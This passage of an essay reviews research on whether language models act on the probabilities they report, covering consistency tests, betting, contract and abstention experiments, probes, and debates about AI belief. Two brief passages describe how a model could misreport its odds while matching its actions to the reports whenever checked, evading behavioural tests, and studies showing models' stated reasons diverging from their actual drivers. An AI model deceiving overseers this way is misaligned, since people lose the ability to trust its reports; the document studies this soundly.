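Nobody knows the right values of d for a real model, so the researchers sort the reports into five groups and look for any values that make the total rise from each group to the next. This test is lenient. A model that ruled out the condition more often as its reported probability of the condition rose would also pass, because the search allows values of d that favor wrong diagnoses.

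### What passing and failing mean

The two tests come from a broad definition of a near-rational agent. Such an agent chooses how often to take each action so as to maximise

Σ qₐ × (expected utility of a) − C(q),

where C is a penalty that can make it spread its choices over several actions instead of always taking the best one. One version of C gives the multinomial logit that Yamin and colleagues used to estimate models' costs. Others describe an agent that stays close to a default policy, or one whose preferences vary at random.

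In this formula, the evidence affects the action only through the agent's belief. Once the belief is fixed, so is the probability of each choice, and the choice can't carry any further information about the weather. Sufficiency therefore holds. It also holds for agents that exaggerate small probabilities or fear losses more than they value gains, provided that the evidence affects their actions only through their belief.

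*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proves that a system passes both tests if and only if some near-rational agent could hold the reported probability as its belief and produce the same pattern of reports, choices and outcomes. One direction of the proof requires the definition to allow an agent that is indifferent between several mixtures of actions. Without assumptions about the agent's utility, reports, choices and outcomes from a single task can't support any stronger test.

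A pass shows only that the data haven't refuted the report, and the researchers warn that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass. A model could do this simply by halving the odds in every report. Days that shared a report would still share one, and the reports would stay in the same order, so a model that would pass with honest reports would also pass with these. The tests therefore can't detect consistent bias of the kind that would double an estimated cost ratio. A calibration check could, but only if the model's real beliefs were accurate.

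A model can also fail the test without hiding its beliefs. Suppose it believes that some patients have a 20% chance of disease and others 40%, but its reports are imprecise, so it sometimes reports 30% for patients of both kinds. Among the patients for whom it reports 30%, it will diagnose the disease more readily in those it believes have a 40% chance. Its actions then reveal more than its reports do.

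Preferences can have a similar effect. A model might report 30% for both a young patient and an old one, but diagnose the old one more readily because it treats a missed illness as more harmful in older patients. If older patients also have the disease more often than the model estimates, its diagnoses will contain information about who is ill that its reported probabilities lack. The definition excludes such agents by letting utility depend only on the action and the true state, not on other facts about the patient. Without that restriction, some utility function could explain any behaviour, so no model could fail the tests.

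### Results from four medical tasks

The researchers applied the tests to the same four conditions and four model settings that Yamin and colleagues used to estimate costs. For each condition, they took 200 cases and asked every question five times. In the decision prompt, they gave no costs and asked the model whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They treated a "no" to the first question as deferring.

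A statistical test rejected sufficiency in all 16 combinations of condition and model. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers predicted each patient's true state from the report alone and from the report and action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error for new patients.

| Condition | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
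|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Colic | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

Many of the gains are small, and only eight of the 16 have a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. With 1,000 answers for each combination, a test can detect a dependence too weak to matter much. The gains are clearly larger for Llama 4 Scout and for heart disease. The researchers conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair on average but not for heart disease, where DeepSeek R1 had the largest gap of the four models.

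They also recalibrated the reports and repeated the test. Sufficiency still failed in all 16 combinations, and the estimated dependence rose in 15 of them. One likely reason is that their recalibration method can give different reports the same value, which loses some of the information in them.

The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved with the reports. In six more, the results were consistent with choices that sometimes didn't move but never moved the wrong way. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever violated monotonicity, by a small margin. No model showed a clearly positive result on diabetes. On colic, Llama had both the strongest monotonic pattern of all 16 combinations and the strongest dependence between action and truth, so a report can guide choices while leaving out much of the information the model uses.

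The study also tested whether describing a scoring rule changes the probability a model reports, a question raised by the experiments on people. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, adding a sentence about squared error changed the reports by about as much as they varied between repeats. For Llama, the typical change was 22 percentage points, more than twice its variation between repeats.

### The rules of probability

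Another way to check a model's beliefs is to see whether they fit together. Suppose a model says that 30% of patients like this one smoke, and that the chance of heart disease is 50% for a smoker and 10% for a non-smoker. It should then give a patient whose smoking status is unknown a probability of

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%.

If the model reports 35%, its probabilities are inconsistent. On such a test, models were typically much less consistent than a statistical predictor trained on the reference probabilities. No model was best throughout, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

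Researchers who find that an AI system's reported probabilities are consistent with each other can't assume that the system acts on them, or the reverse. A person, for example, can sincerely act on a 35% chance without noticing that it conflicts with their other estimates.

### One hidden number

If a report is a noisy reading of a belief, a natural approach is to take several readings and estimate the belief from them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) assume that a model has one hidden number z between 0 and 1 for each case, and that all its answers about the case depend on z. They then test how well an estimate of z from some of the answers predicts the others.

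The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, a model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves secretly among them, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

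Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range or in words such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented each of four decision thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, for example, a model might receive any of these instructions:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
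- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.

To connect z with decisions, Smolin and Wilder use the equation

logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and β is positive. The model acts half the time when logit(z) = −α/β, so that value of z is its decision threshold, and β measures how sharply it switches. With a threshold of 25% and a β of 2, a model that believes 40% acts 80% of the time. With a β of 10, it acts almost always. Each prompt has its own α and β, but z is the same for all 16.

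In the equation, a higher z always makes action more likely (monotonicity), and z must account for all the links between a model's answers (a kind of sufficiency). Reported probabilities scatter around z, so z is on the same scale as the reports. If a model always halved its odds when reporting, z would have the same bias.

### Strong models and weak ones

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. In new cases, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured accuracy by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. As with AUROC, guessing scores 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

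Adding a second hidden number barely improved the predictions for any model. If a model had used one estimate for betting and an unrelated one for screening, the second number should have helped more.

The equations also carried over to new situations. When fitted to two of the three ways of presenting a threshold, they predicted a strong model's choices under the third. They also predicted its choices in one domain when fitted to the other two. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models.

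For the best models, asking one question may be enough in place of sixteen, because a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers, measured as the improvement in concordance over guessing. For weaker models, the report was a poorer guide, and the hidden number it was supposed to measure was also less closely related to their actions.

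Strong models also came close to using the thresholds in their instructions, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5 applied stated costs almost perfectly when it could reason. Weaker models' thresholds followed the instructions less reliably and changed with how the choice was presented. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction about costs. Suppose a model reports 60% but refuses a bet at 2 to 1, for which a probability of 33% should be enough. It may have no coherent belief, or it may apply a threshold of 65% to bets. The higher threshold is the better explanation if the model's refusals across many cases follow the same underlying probability as its other answers. Smolin and Wilder don't call the higher threshold irrational, because it could reflect caution about risk.

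Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a model's decisions carried information about the truth beyond z, and for the most capable models the average failure was below 5% on their scale. This check was easier to pass than the one that produced 16 failures out of 16 in the other study. They estimated z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, so z already contained some of the information in that decision. The two studies also used different models and measures. Their results are compatible if strong models have fairly coherent beliefs but any single report of them is slightly imprecise.

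### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A model's belief can also change between the report and the decision. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case in five separate attempts, and asked for a probability five times after each one. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the reasoning attempts. Likelihood answers also predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning.

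In the tests on medical diagnoses, reports and decisions came from separate conversations, so a model's reasoning could lead it to a probability of 20% in one and 40% in the other. Its decision may then contain information missing from its report, even though it was honest both times. Asking both questions after the same reasoning would remove this problem, but could encourage the model to make its decision match a number it has just written.

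### Reporting reasons

Models seem to be worse at reporting why they made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four families of fairly small models to choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep to the treatment. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most in their choice.

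Freedman and Toni used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy and 1.5 for safety, and the chosen drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Efficacy contributes 2 to the choice and safety contributes 3, so safety is the main factor. If the model's stated reason is efficacy, it doesn't match the main factor in the choice.

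The weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random. The stated and inferred drivers differed 42% of the time when the two largest contributions were nearly equal, compared with 11% when one was clearly larger.

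The inferred drivers could be wrong, so Freedman and Toni removed information from the prompt in 314 cases where the inferred driver differed from the attribute the model had named. Removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for removing the named attribute. The models' explanations had some connection to their choices, but the inferred drivers were a better guide.

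These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because a reported probability describes a patient or a game, whereas a stated reason describes the model's own decision process, which may be harder for it to describe. The results fit better with Yamin and colleagues' finding that models' stated costs described their choices less well than costs fitted to those choices. A model's account of the odds therefore deserves more trust than its account of its priorities, though differences in tasks and models make this comparison rough.

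### Whether prediction is enough

A kidney-risk calculator that turns on a light when the risk exceeds a set probability would do very well on Smolin and Wilder's test, because one hidden number would predict everything it did. Few people would say that the calculator believes anything, so we might doubt that passing the test shows that a model has beliefs.

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. A defender can reply that a calculator has only one response to one question, while people's beliefs affect their behaviour in countless situations. By this reasoning, a model that uses the same estimate for screening, betting and weighing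 costs is closer to being a believer than a calculator is.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues that whether a system believes something doesn't depend on what it is like deep inside. On a purely behavioural view, something made of solid balsa wood would think plaid dungarees are hideous if it could always act and react exactly like a person who thinks so. Schwitzgebel's own view also counts conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the sight of the dungarees. Because it may be impossible to settle whether AI systems are conscious, he suggests the term "belief*" for a state that has everything belief has except the conscious part.

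Chalmers similarly describes models as having "quasi-beliefs" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but offers this only as the definition of a new word. People can then use the word without first agreeing on what real belief requires.

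Others want evidence from inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as a belief:

- accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer;
- coherence: it fits together logically and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence;
- uniformity: the same method of reading it works for different subjects;
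- use: the model relies on it when deciding what to write.

Each criterion comes in degrees, and none is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence is not enough either, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent as one that tracks "this is true".

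Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers shift its internal representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

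*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* presents its tests as a way to apply the use criterion. The tests cover part of that criterion by checking whether a reported number is connected to the model's choices. But Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion is about how the model uses something inside it, and a report or a statistically inferred z could summarise the model's behaviour without corresponding to any single internal state. They also doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, partly because models at the time did little besides produce text. There is less reason for that doubt now that models work as agents and Smolin and Wilder have found stable patterns across 24,000 answers per model.

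Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for the representations. For example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and probes could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. The hidden-number results are relevant to that question, but they cover only single yes/no decisions, not longer plans.

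Some sceptics reject words such as "believes" for AI systems. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that such words encourage people to see models as more human than they are. A related argument is that a model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to track the truth in the process.

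Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. Splitting the regret requires a number, on the right scale, that summarises the information the model uses about the odds, whether or not that number counts as a belief.

The dispute matters more for deception, because deceiving someone requires believing something other than what one says. A model could keep track of the true odds internally while reporting false ones, and match its actions to those reports whenever someone might be checking. It would then pass both tests. Evidence that it had the true odds would have to come from its internal activity, or from its behaviour when it didn't expect a check.

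## Do models act on the confidence they report?

Two papers from late 2025 appear to disagree about whether models act on the probabilities they report. Pal and colleagues found that models often bet against their own estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, but that the estimates were too high. Calibration is the main thing to fix if Barkan and colleagues are right, but Pal and colleagues' finding suggests that even a well-calibrated model may decide badly.

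### Bets on real events

Pal and colleagues first tested seven models on artificial bets. For example, a market prices heads on a fair coin at 25%, and the model has $100 to bet. Heads is underpriced, so a bettor who wants to maximise the logarithm of wealth should stake (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) of the money on it, or about $33. Most of the models could bet correctly in cases like this, even though one of the two worked examples in their instructions was wrong. That example gives $13.30 as the right stake on tails for someone who puts the chance of heads at 15%, but the formula gives $40.

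The main test used 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. A model first gave its probability that the answer was "yes". In a separate conversation, it saw a market price and had to place a bet. If it had reported 60% and the price was 45%, it should have bet on "yes", which was underpriced by its own estimate.

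Models often bet in the opposite direction to the one their confidence implied. The two directions matched at most 79% of the time for any combination of model, betting goal and method of measuring confidence, and several models, including the GPT models, bet on the wrong side most of the time. The models also chose the size of their bets poorly. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of wealth, most models' bets were further from the ideal, on average, than not betting would have been.

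Each model still mostly chose the same sides when the goal changed to maximising expected money, with a correlation of 85% to 90%, so the bets weren't random. But the reported probabilities don't seem to have guided them.

Two other tests were less demanding. In one, a model answered trivia questions and then, in a separate conversation, could use a search tool instead of answering if it was unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should search more often, and give in to the user more often, when it is less confident. The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and checked whether the rate of searching or giving in rose as confidence fell. A score of 1 means the groups were in exactly the expected order, and −1 means they were in the reverse order.

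On the user challenges, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. The GPT models were the most consistent when defending answers but usually bet against their own probabilities, so a model's consistency on one task is a poor guide to its consistency on another.

The result can also depend on how researchers measure confidence. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when Pal and colleagues used token probabilities and 0.64 when they used repeated sampling, although the model's responses to the challenges were the same in both cases. The negative score suggests that the model defended the answers it doubted most, and the positive score suggests roughly the opposite.

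Good calibration didn't ensure consistent actions. In the revised paper, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17 across the tests. An earlier version, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, reported correlations for bets from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the goal and the measure of confidence. With seven models, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance, so the negative ones don't show that calibration makes betting worse. But given these results, a user has little reason to assume that a well-calibrated model will act on its forecasts.

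### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues put models in the position of a freelance programmer. In each trial, a model was offered nine short programming tasks, one after another. Each task paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result, which stayed in the conversation when the next offer arrived.

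The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts, each of either kind, can come in 2⁹ = 512 orders, and the study used each order once, so exactly half of all the contracts were within a model's abilities. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the half it could do and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

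All the models were overconfident. Even after several failures, their average estimated chance of success stayed above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat but accepted far fewer contracts, and its profit rose. By the fifth offer, it was accepting half the contracts, which was the ideal rate.

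Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became choosier about which tasks it accepted, though it was no better at telling which ones it could do. Suppose a model earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, and it faces 50 tasks it can do and 50 it can't. If it accepts 48 of the first group and 40 of the second, it earns $8. If it accepts only 35 and 15, it gives up $13 in earnings but avoids $25 in losses, so its profit rises to $20.

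### Are the decisions rational?

In one of two tests of the models' decisions, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold of reported confidence at each level of past profit, with the model accepting contracts above it and declining those below it. The best thresholds correctly classified nearly all decisions. This is evidence that the reports and decisions were connected, but it is weaker for models that accepted almost every contract. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero classifies 95% of its decisions correctly.

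They also calculated how much each model seemed to value money, and found that every model preferred more money to less, as a rational agent should. But this result was bound to appear. A model at its threshold p is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × (value of the next dollar) = (1 − p) × (value of the last dollar).

For any threshold between 0 and 1, if the last dollar has a positive value, the next one does too. The calculation would have produced the same result for a model with very strange preferences.

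Explaining a high threshold by risk aversion can also imply implausible values. If a model accepts only when it reports at least 75%, each extra dollar must be worth a third as much to it as the one before, so the fifth dollar would be worth about 1% of the first. Barkan and colleagues interpret high thresholds as risk aversion, but a simpler explanation is that the model reports 75% when the belief guiding its decision is closer to 50%. In that case, the model may be following the instruction to maximise profit while overstating its confidence. The decisions alone can't show which explanation is correct.

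The system prompt also told the model to decline any contract it wasn't confident about, and said that accepting a contract and failing showed overconfidence. A model could learn from these instructions to decline more contracts without revising its beliefs.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect whether decisions match reports.

| | Pal and colleagues' bets | Barkan and colleagues' contracts |
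|---|---|---|
| Event | Something in the outside world | The model's own success |
| Report and decision | Separate conversations | The same message |
| The model must compare its estimate with | A market price | 50%, if it wants to maximise profit |
| Preferences | Stated in the prompt | Fitted to the model's choices |
| Measure of confidence | Stated numbers and token probabilities | Stated numbers |

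In the contract test, the model wrote its probability and then its decision on the same line. It could easily make the decision fit the number it had just written, and later experiments suggest that keeping a report in view does improve choices. In the betting test, the model never saw its earlier report. The prompt included an instruction to form an estimate before betting, so the model could have acted sensibly on a new estimate that differed from the old one.

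Whether a decision counts as rational also depends on the standard used. The contract prompt included an instruction to maximise profit, so a model that reports 70% should accept. Barkan and colleagues count declining as rational if the model consistently declines at 70%, because they fit the threshold to its behaviour. Under the stricter standard of the betting test, declining would be a mistake, even though it might save money. If the model actually succeeds on 40% of such contracts, accepting loses $0.20 on average. In the terms used for splitting regret, following the report has a belief loss of $0.20, and declining offsets it with a residual of −$0.20.

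A difference in preferences can't explain the reversed bets in the same way. A very cautious bettor who has to bet can put $1 on the underpriced side, so caution can explain a small bet but not a bet on the worse side.

The bets are also harder to get right, because the better side isn't always the more likely one. If a model thinks an event has a 30% chance and the market price implies 20%, it should bet on "yes" even though "no" is more likely. A model that always bets on the outcome it expects will get this wrong. The same model would do well in the contract test, where the payoffs are equal and accepting is right whenever success is more likely than failure. The coin toss wouldn't reveal this mistake either, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

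I think this is a strong candidate for the cause of the reversed bets, since it would also explain why models chose the same sides under both goals.

 

The choice of models probably matters less. Both papers tested a mix of small and large models, including GPT-4o. Barkan and colleagues used a somewhat newer set, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but switched off extended reasoning for the contracts so that models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances. All of these models are now at least a year old. Smolin and Wilder found more recently that one hidden number predicts most of a strong model's choices, including bets, which suggests that the gap may have narrowed.

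### Seeing the market price

One objection to the betting test is that the price changes the model's belief. The price may reflect information the model lacks, so a model that reported 70% might reasonably lower its estimate when shown a price of 45%.

Moving the model's estimate part of the way towards the price doesn't reverse its bet. If the estimate moves halfway, it becomes 57.5%, which is still above 45%, so the model should still bet on "yes" but stake about $23 instead of $45. If the model adopts the price as its estimate, neither bet has an expected profit. Since the prompt requires a bet, the model might then choose a side at random and agree with its report about half the time.

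Ordinary variation between conversations can't explain a majority of reversed bets either. Suppose a model's estimate for a question is above the price with probability q each time we ask. Two independent estimates then fall on the same side of the price with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half.

A subtler version of the objection is stronger. Suppose the model's own evidence supports 70%, and the price of 80% reflects separate evidence that the model lacks. Starting from even odds, the model should multiply the two sets of odds, 7 to 3 and 4 to 1, to get 28 to 3, or about 90%. It should then bet on "yes", although it would have bet on "no" before taking the price into account. A model that combines evidence in this way always backs the side its own evidence favours, so its bets look exactly like those of a model that ignores the price and backs the likelier outcome.

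This defence requires the market's evidence to be independent of the model's, which is doubtful when both rely largely on public news. The model was also told in the prompt that the market was inefficient and might not reflect the true odds. But the defence could still hold, so a reversed bet doesn't prove irrationality unless the experimenter makes the price uninformative.

### Evidence from internal activity

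Researchers can read a model's beliefs from its internal activity instead of relying on its reports. Okcu and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a text maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate its belief about the state of the maze, and inferred its preferences from its moves. They then asked how well each move served those preferences, given that belief.

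Their calculation splits the loss from a move into two parts. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that it should go left and 40% sure that it should go right, and that the correct move is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Given those beliefs, going left is worth 0.6 on average and going right is worth 0.4. An agent that goes right loses 0.2 by acting against its belief, which the researchers call the belief-action gap, and 0.4 because it doesn't know which move is correct. Unlike Sun and colleagues' residual, this gap can't be negative, because it compares the action with the best one according to the agent's own belief.

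Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's actions and its beliefs was 0.47 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.27 after the model had reasoned. The loss from uncertainty rose with reasoning, from 0.21 to 0.31. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

The measurements behind this result are rough. The inferred preferences predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, while random guessing among the four moves would get 25% right. The researchers also fitted the preferences separately for the two conditions, so the gap may have changed partly because the fitted preferences did. The apparent uncertainty may also come from the probes rather than the model. The map showed the model exactly where it was, yet after reasoning the probe identified the right square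 only 13% of the time.

The study's results from a separate maze with four rooms are easier to interpret. The researchers trained the same kind of preference model on the AI's internal activity, once to predict the AI's actual moves and once to predict the best moves. Accuracy was 45% for the actual moves and 96% for the best ones. The internal activity contained the information needed to choose well, but the AI's moves often didn't reflect it.

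The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. The favoured move changed in 682 cases, but the correctness of the model's reports about its surroundings changed in only 14 of them. In 161 cases, the model switched from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of these all six of its reports were still correct. As far as those six reports show, mistaken beliefs don't explain these 66 switches.

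Changing the model's written reasoning had a large effect on its choice of move. When the researchers gave it reasoning copied from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that fitted the copied text, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made. Targeted changes to its internal activity had little effect. One produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random change of the same size. A probe can find information that the model isn't using, although these changes may have missed the place where the model was using that information.

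The maze results favour Pal and colleagues' side of the dispute, since the model often failed to use information it had. However, the results come from one fairly small model in a simple setting, and the evidence on preferences is too weak to rule out that the model sometimes preferred something other than the goal.

### Answering or abstaining

A common way to test whether a model acts on its confidence is to let it decide whether to answer a question. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

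The rate depends both on how well a model can tell when it is wrong and on how readily it guesses, so the rate alone doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is much better at recognizing its errors. Suppose two models would each get 55 of 100 questions right if they answered them all. The first correctly assigns itself a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. The second can't tell which questions it is more likely to get right, so it gives itself a 55% chance on every one.

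| Model | Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can tell questions apart | Answers if above 60% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Can tell questions apart | Answers everything | 55 | 45 | 0 | 100% |
| Can't tell questions apart | Answers if above 60% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Can't tell questions apart | Answers everything | 55 | 45 | 0 | 100% |

The guess rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. The model with no self-knowledge gets the best rate in the table by refusing to answer anything. The model with good self-knowledge gets the worst rate if it always answers, even though that is the right policy when a wrong answer is no worse than not answering. To interpret a guess rate, we need to know how confident the model was and how much worse a wrong answer was than not answering.

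In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured confidence separately from willingness to answer. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain and recorded the models' confidence, then repeated the questions with an option to decline. With that option, GPT-4o's right answers fell from 637 to 300. It answered 134 questions wrongly and abstained on 566, so it guessed on 19% of the questions it didn't get right.

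GPT-4o's earlier confidence was a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than the difficulty or wording of the questions. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%, so it was quite cautious. The prompt probably contributed to this caution, because it advised the model to be "safe" and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

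Confidence left much of the models' abstention unexplained. Declining questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the rest only from 64% to 69%, and the rise should have been much larger if it had declined exactly the questions it was least sure of. Asking models in a separate step to rate their confidence in words added information about when all four tested models would abstain, even though these ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

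Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They found a direction in that activity that distinguished confident answers from hesitant ones, then shifted the activity along it while asking the model 500 new questions. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they shifted it towards low confidence and on 7% when they shifted it towards high confidence.

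This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate confidence. The researchers defined a confident answer as one whose probability was well above that of the abstain option. The direction they found may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, in which case pushing along it would naturally change how often the model abstains.

In a final test, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence still helped predict its choices. But it didn't apply the thresholds accurately. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below that, yet it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that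 worked well. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose, so the results describe models that were already willing to abstain.

### Stating the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models what a wrong answer would cost. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100. By the same threshold rule as for hail warnings, answering is worthwhile when

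confidence ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. A model that is 80% confident should therefore answer in the first case and abstain in the other two.

The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they mostly got wrong. Their reported confidence also barely changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

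The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored if it had followed its reported confidence. The table shows some results from Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and adjusted for penalty size.

| Model | Average reported confidence | Decisions that fitted it | Actual score | Score from following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
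| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Every model would have done better by acting on the confidence it reported. For GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, this would have removed nearly all of the loss, so their main fault was in deciding whether to answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than half of the loss would have remained, because it reported very high confidence in many wrong answers. Models' failure to act on their own uncertainty, which Wang and colleagues emphasise, is only part of the problem, since a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and beaten all of these results.

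The study also weakens the idea that models act consistently whenever they give a report and a decision together, because the mismatch remained in the prompts that asked for both. Calculating a threshold from a penalty may be harder than following a stated threshold, which could explain why Kumaran and colleagues' models responded more. But GPT-5.5 applied stated penalties almost perfectly when it labelled rows of data after reasoning. A strong habit of answering questions, perhaps learned from training and tests that reward right answers and don't punish wrong ones, would explain both results.

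### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would give the same current models both bets and contracts, and change one feature at a time. For the bets, the experimenter would set prices at random and tell the model so, which removes any reason to learn from them. For each question, the experimenter would collect the following in separate conversations, with several repeats:

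- a probability reported without seeing a price;
- a probability reported after seeing the price;
- a bet without a reported probability;
- a probability and a bet in the same message;
- a bet when the prompt supplies a probability and leaves out the question.

Suppose a model reports 30% confidence that an event will happen, and the experimenter offers it one bet priced at 20% and another at 40%. A model that acts on its report should choose "yes" at 20% and "no" at 40%. A model that bets on the more likely outcome will choose "no" both times.

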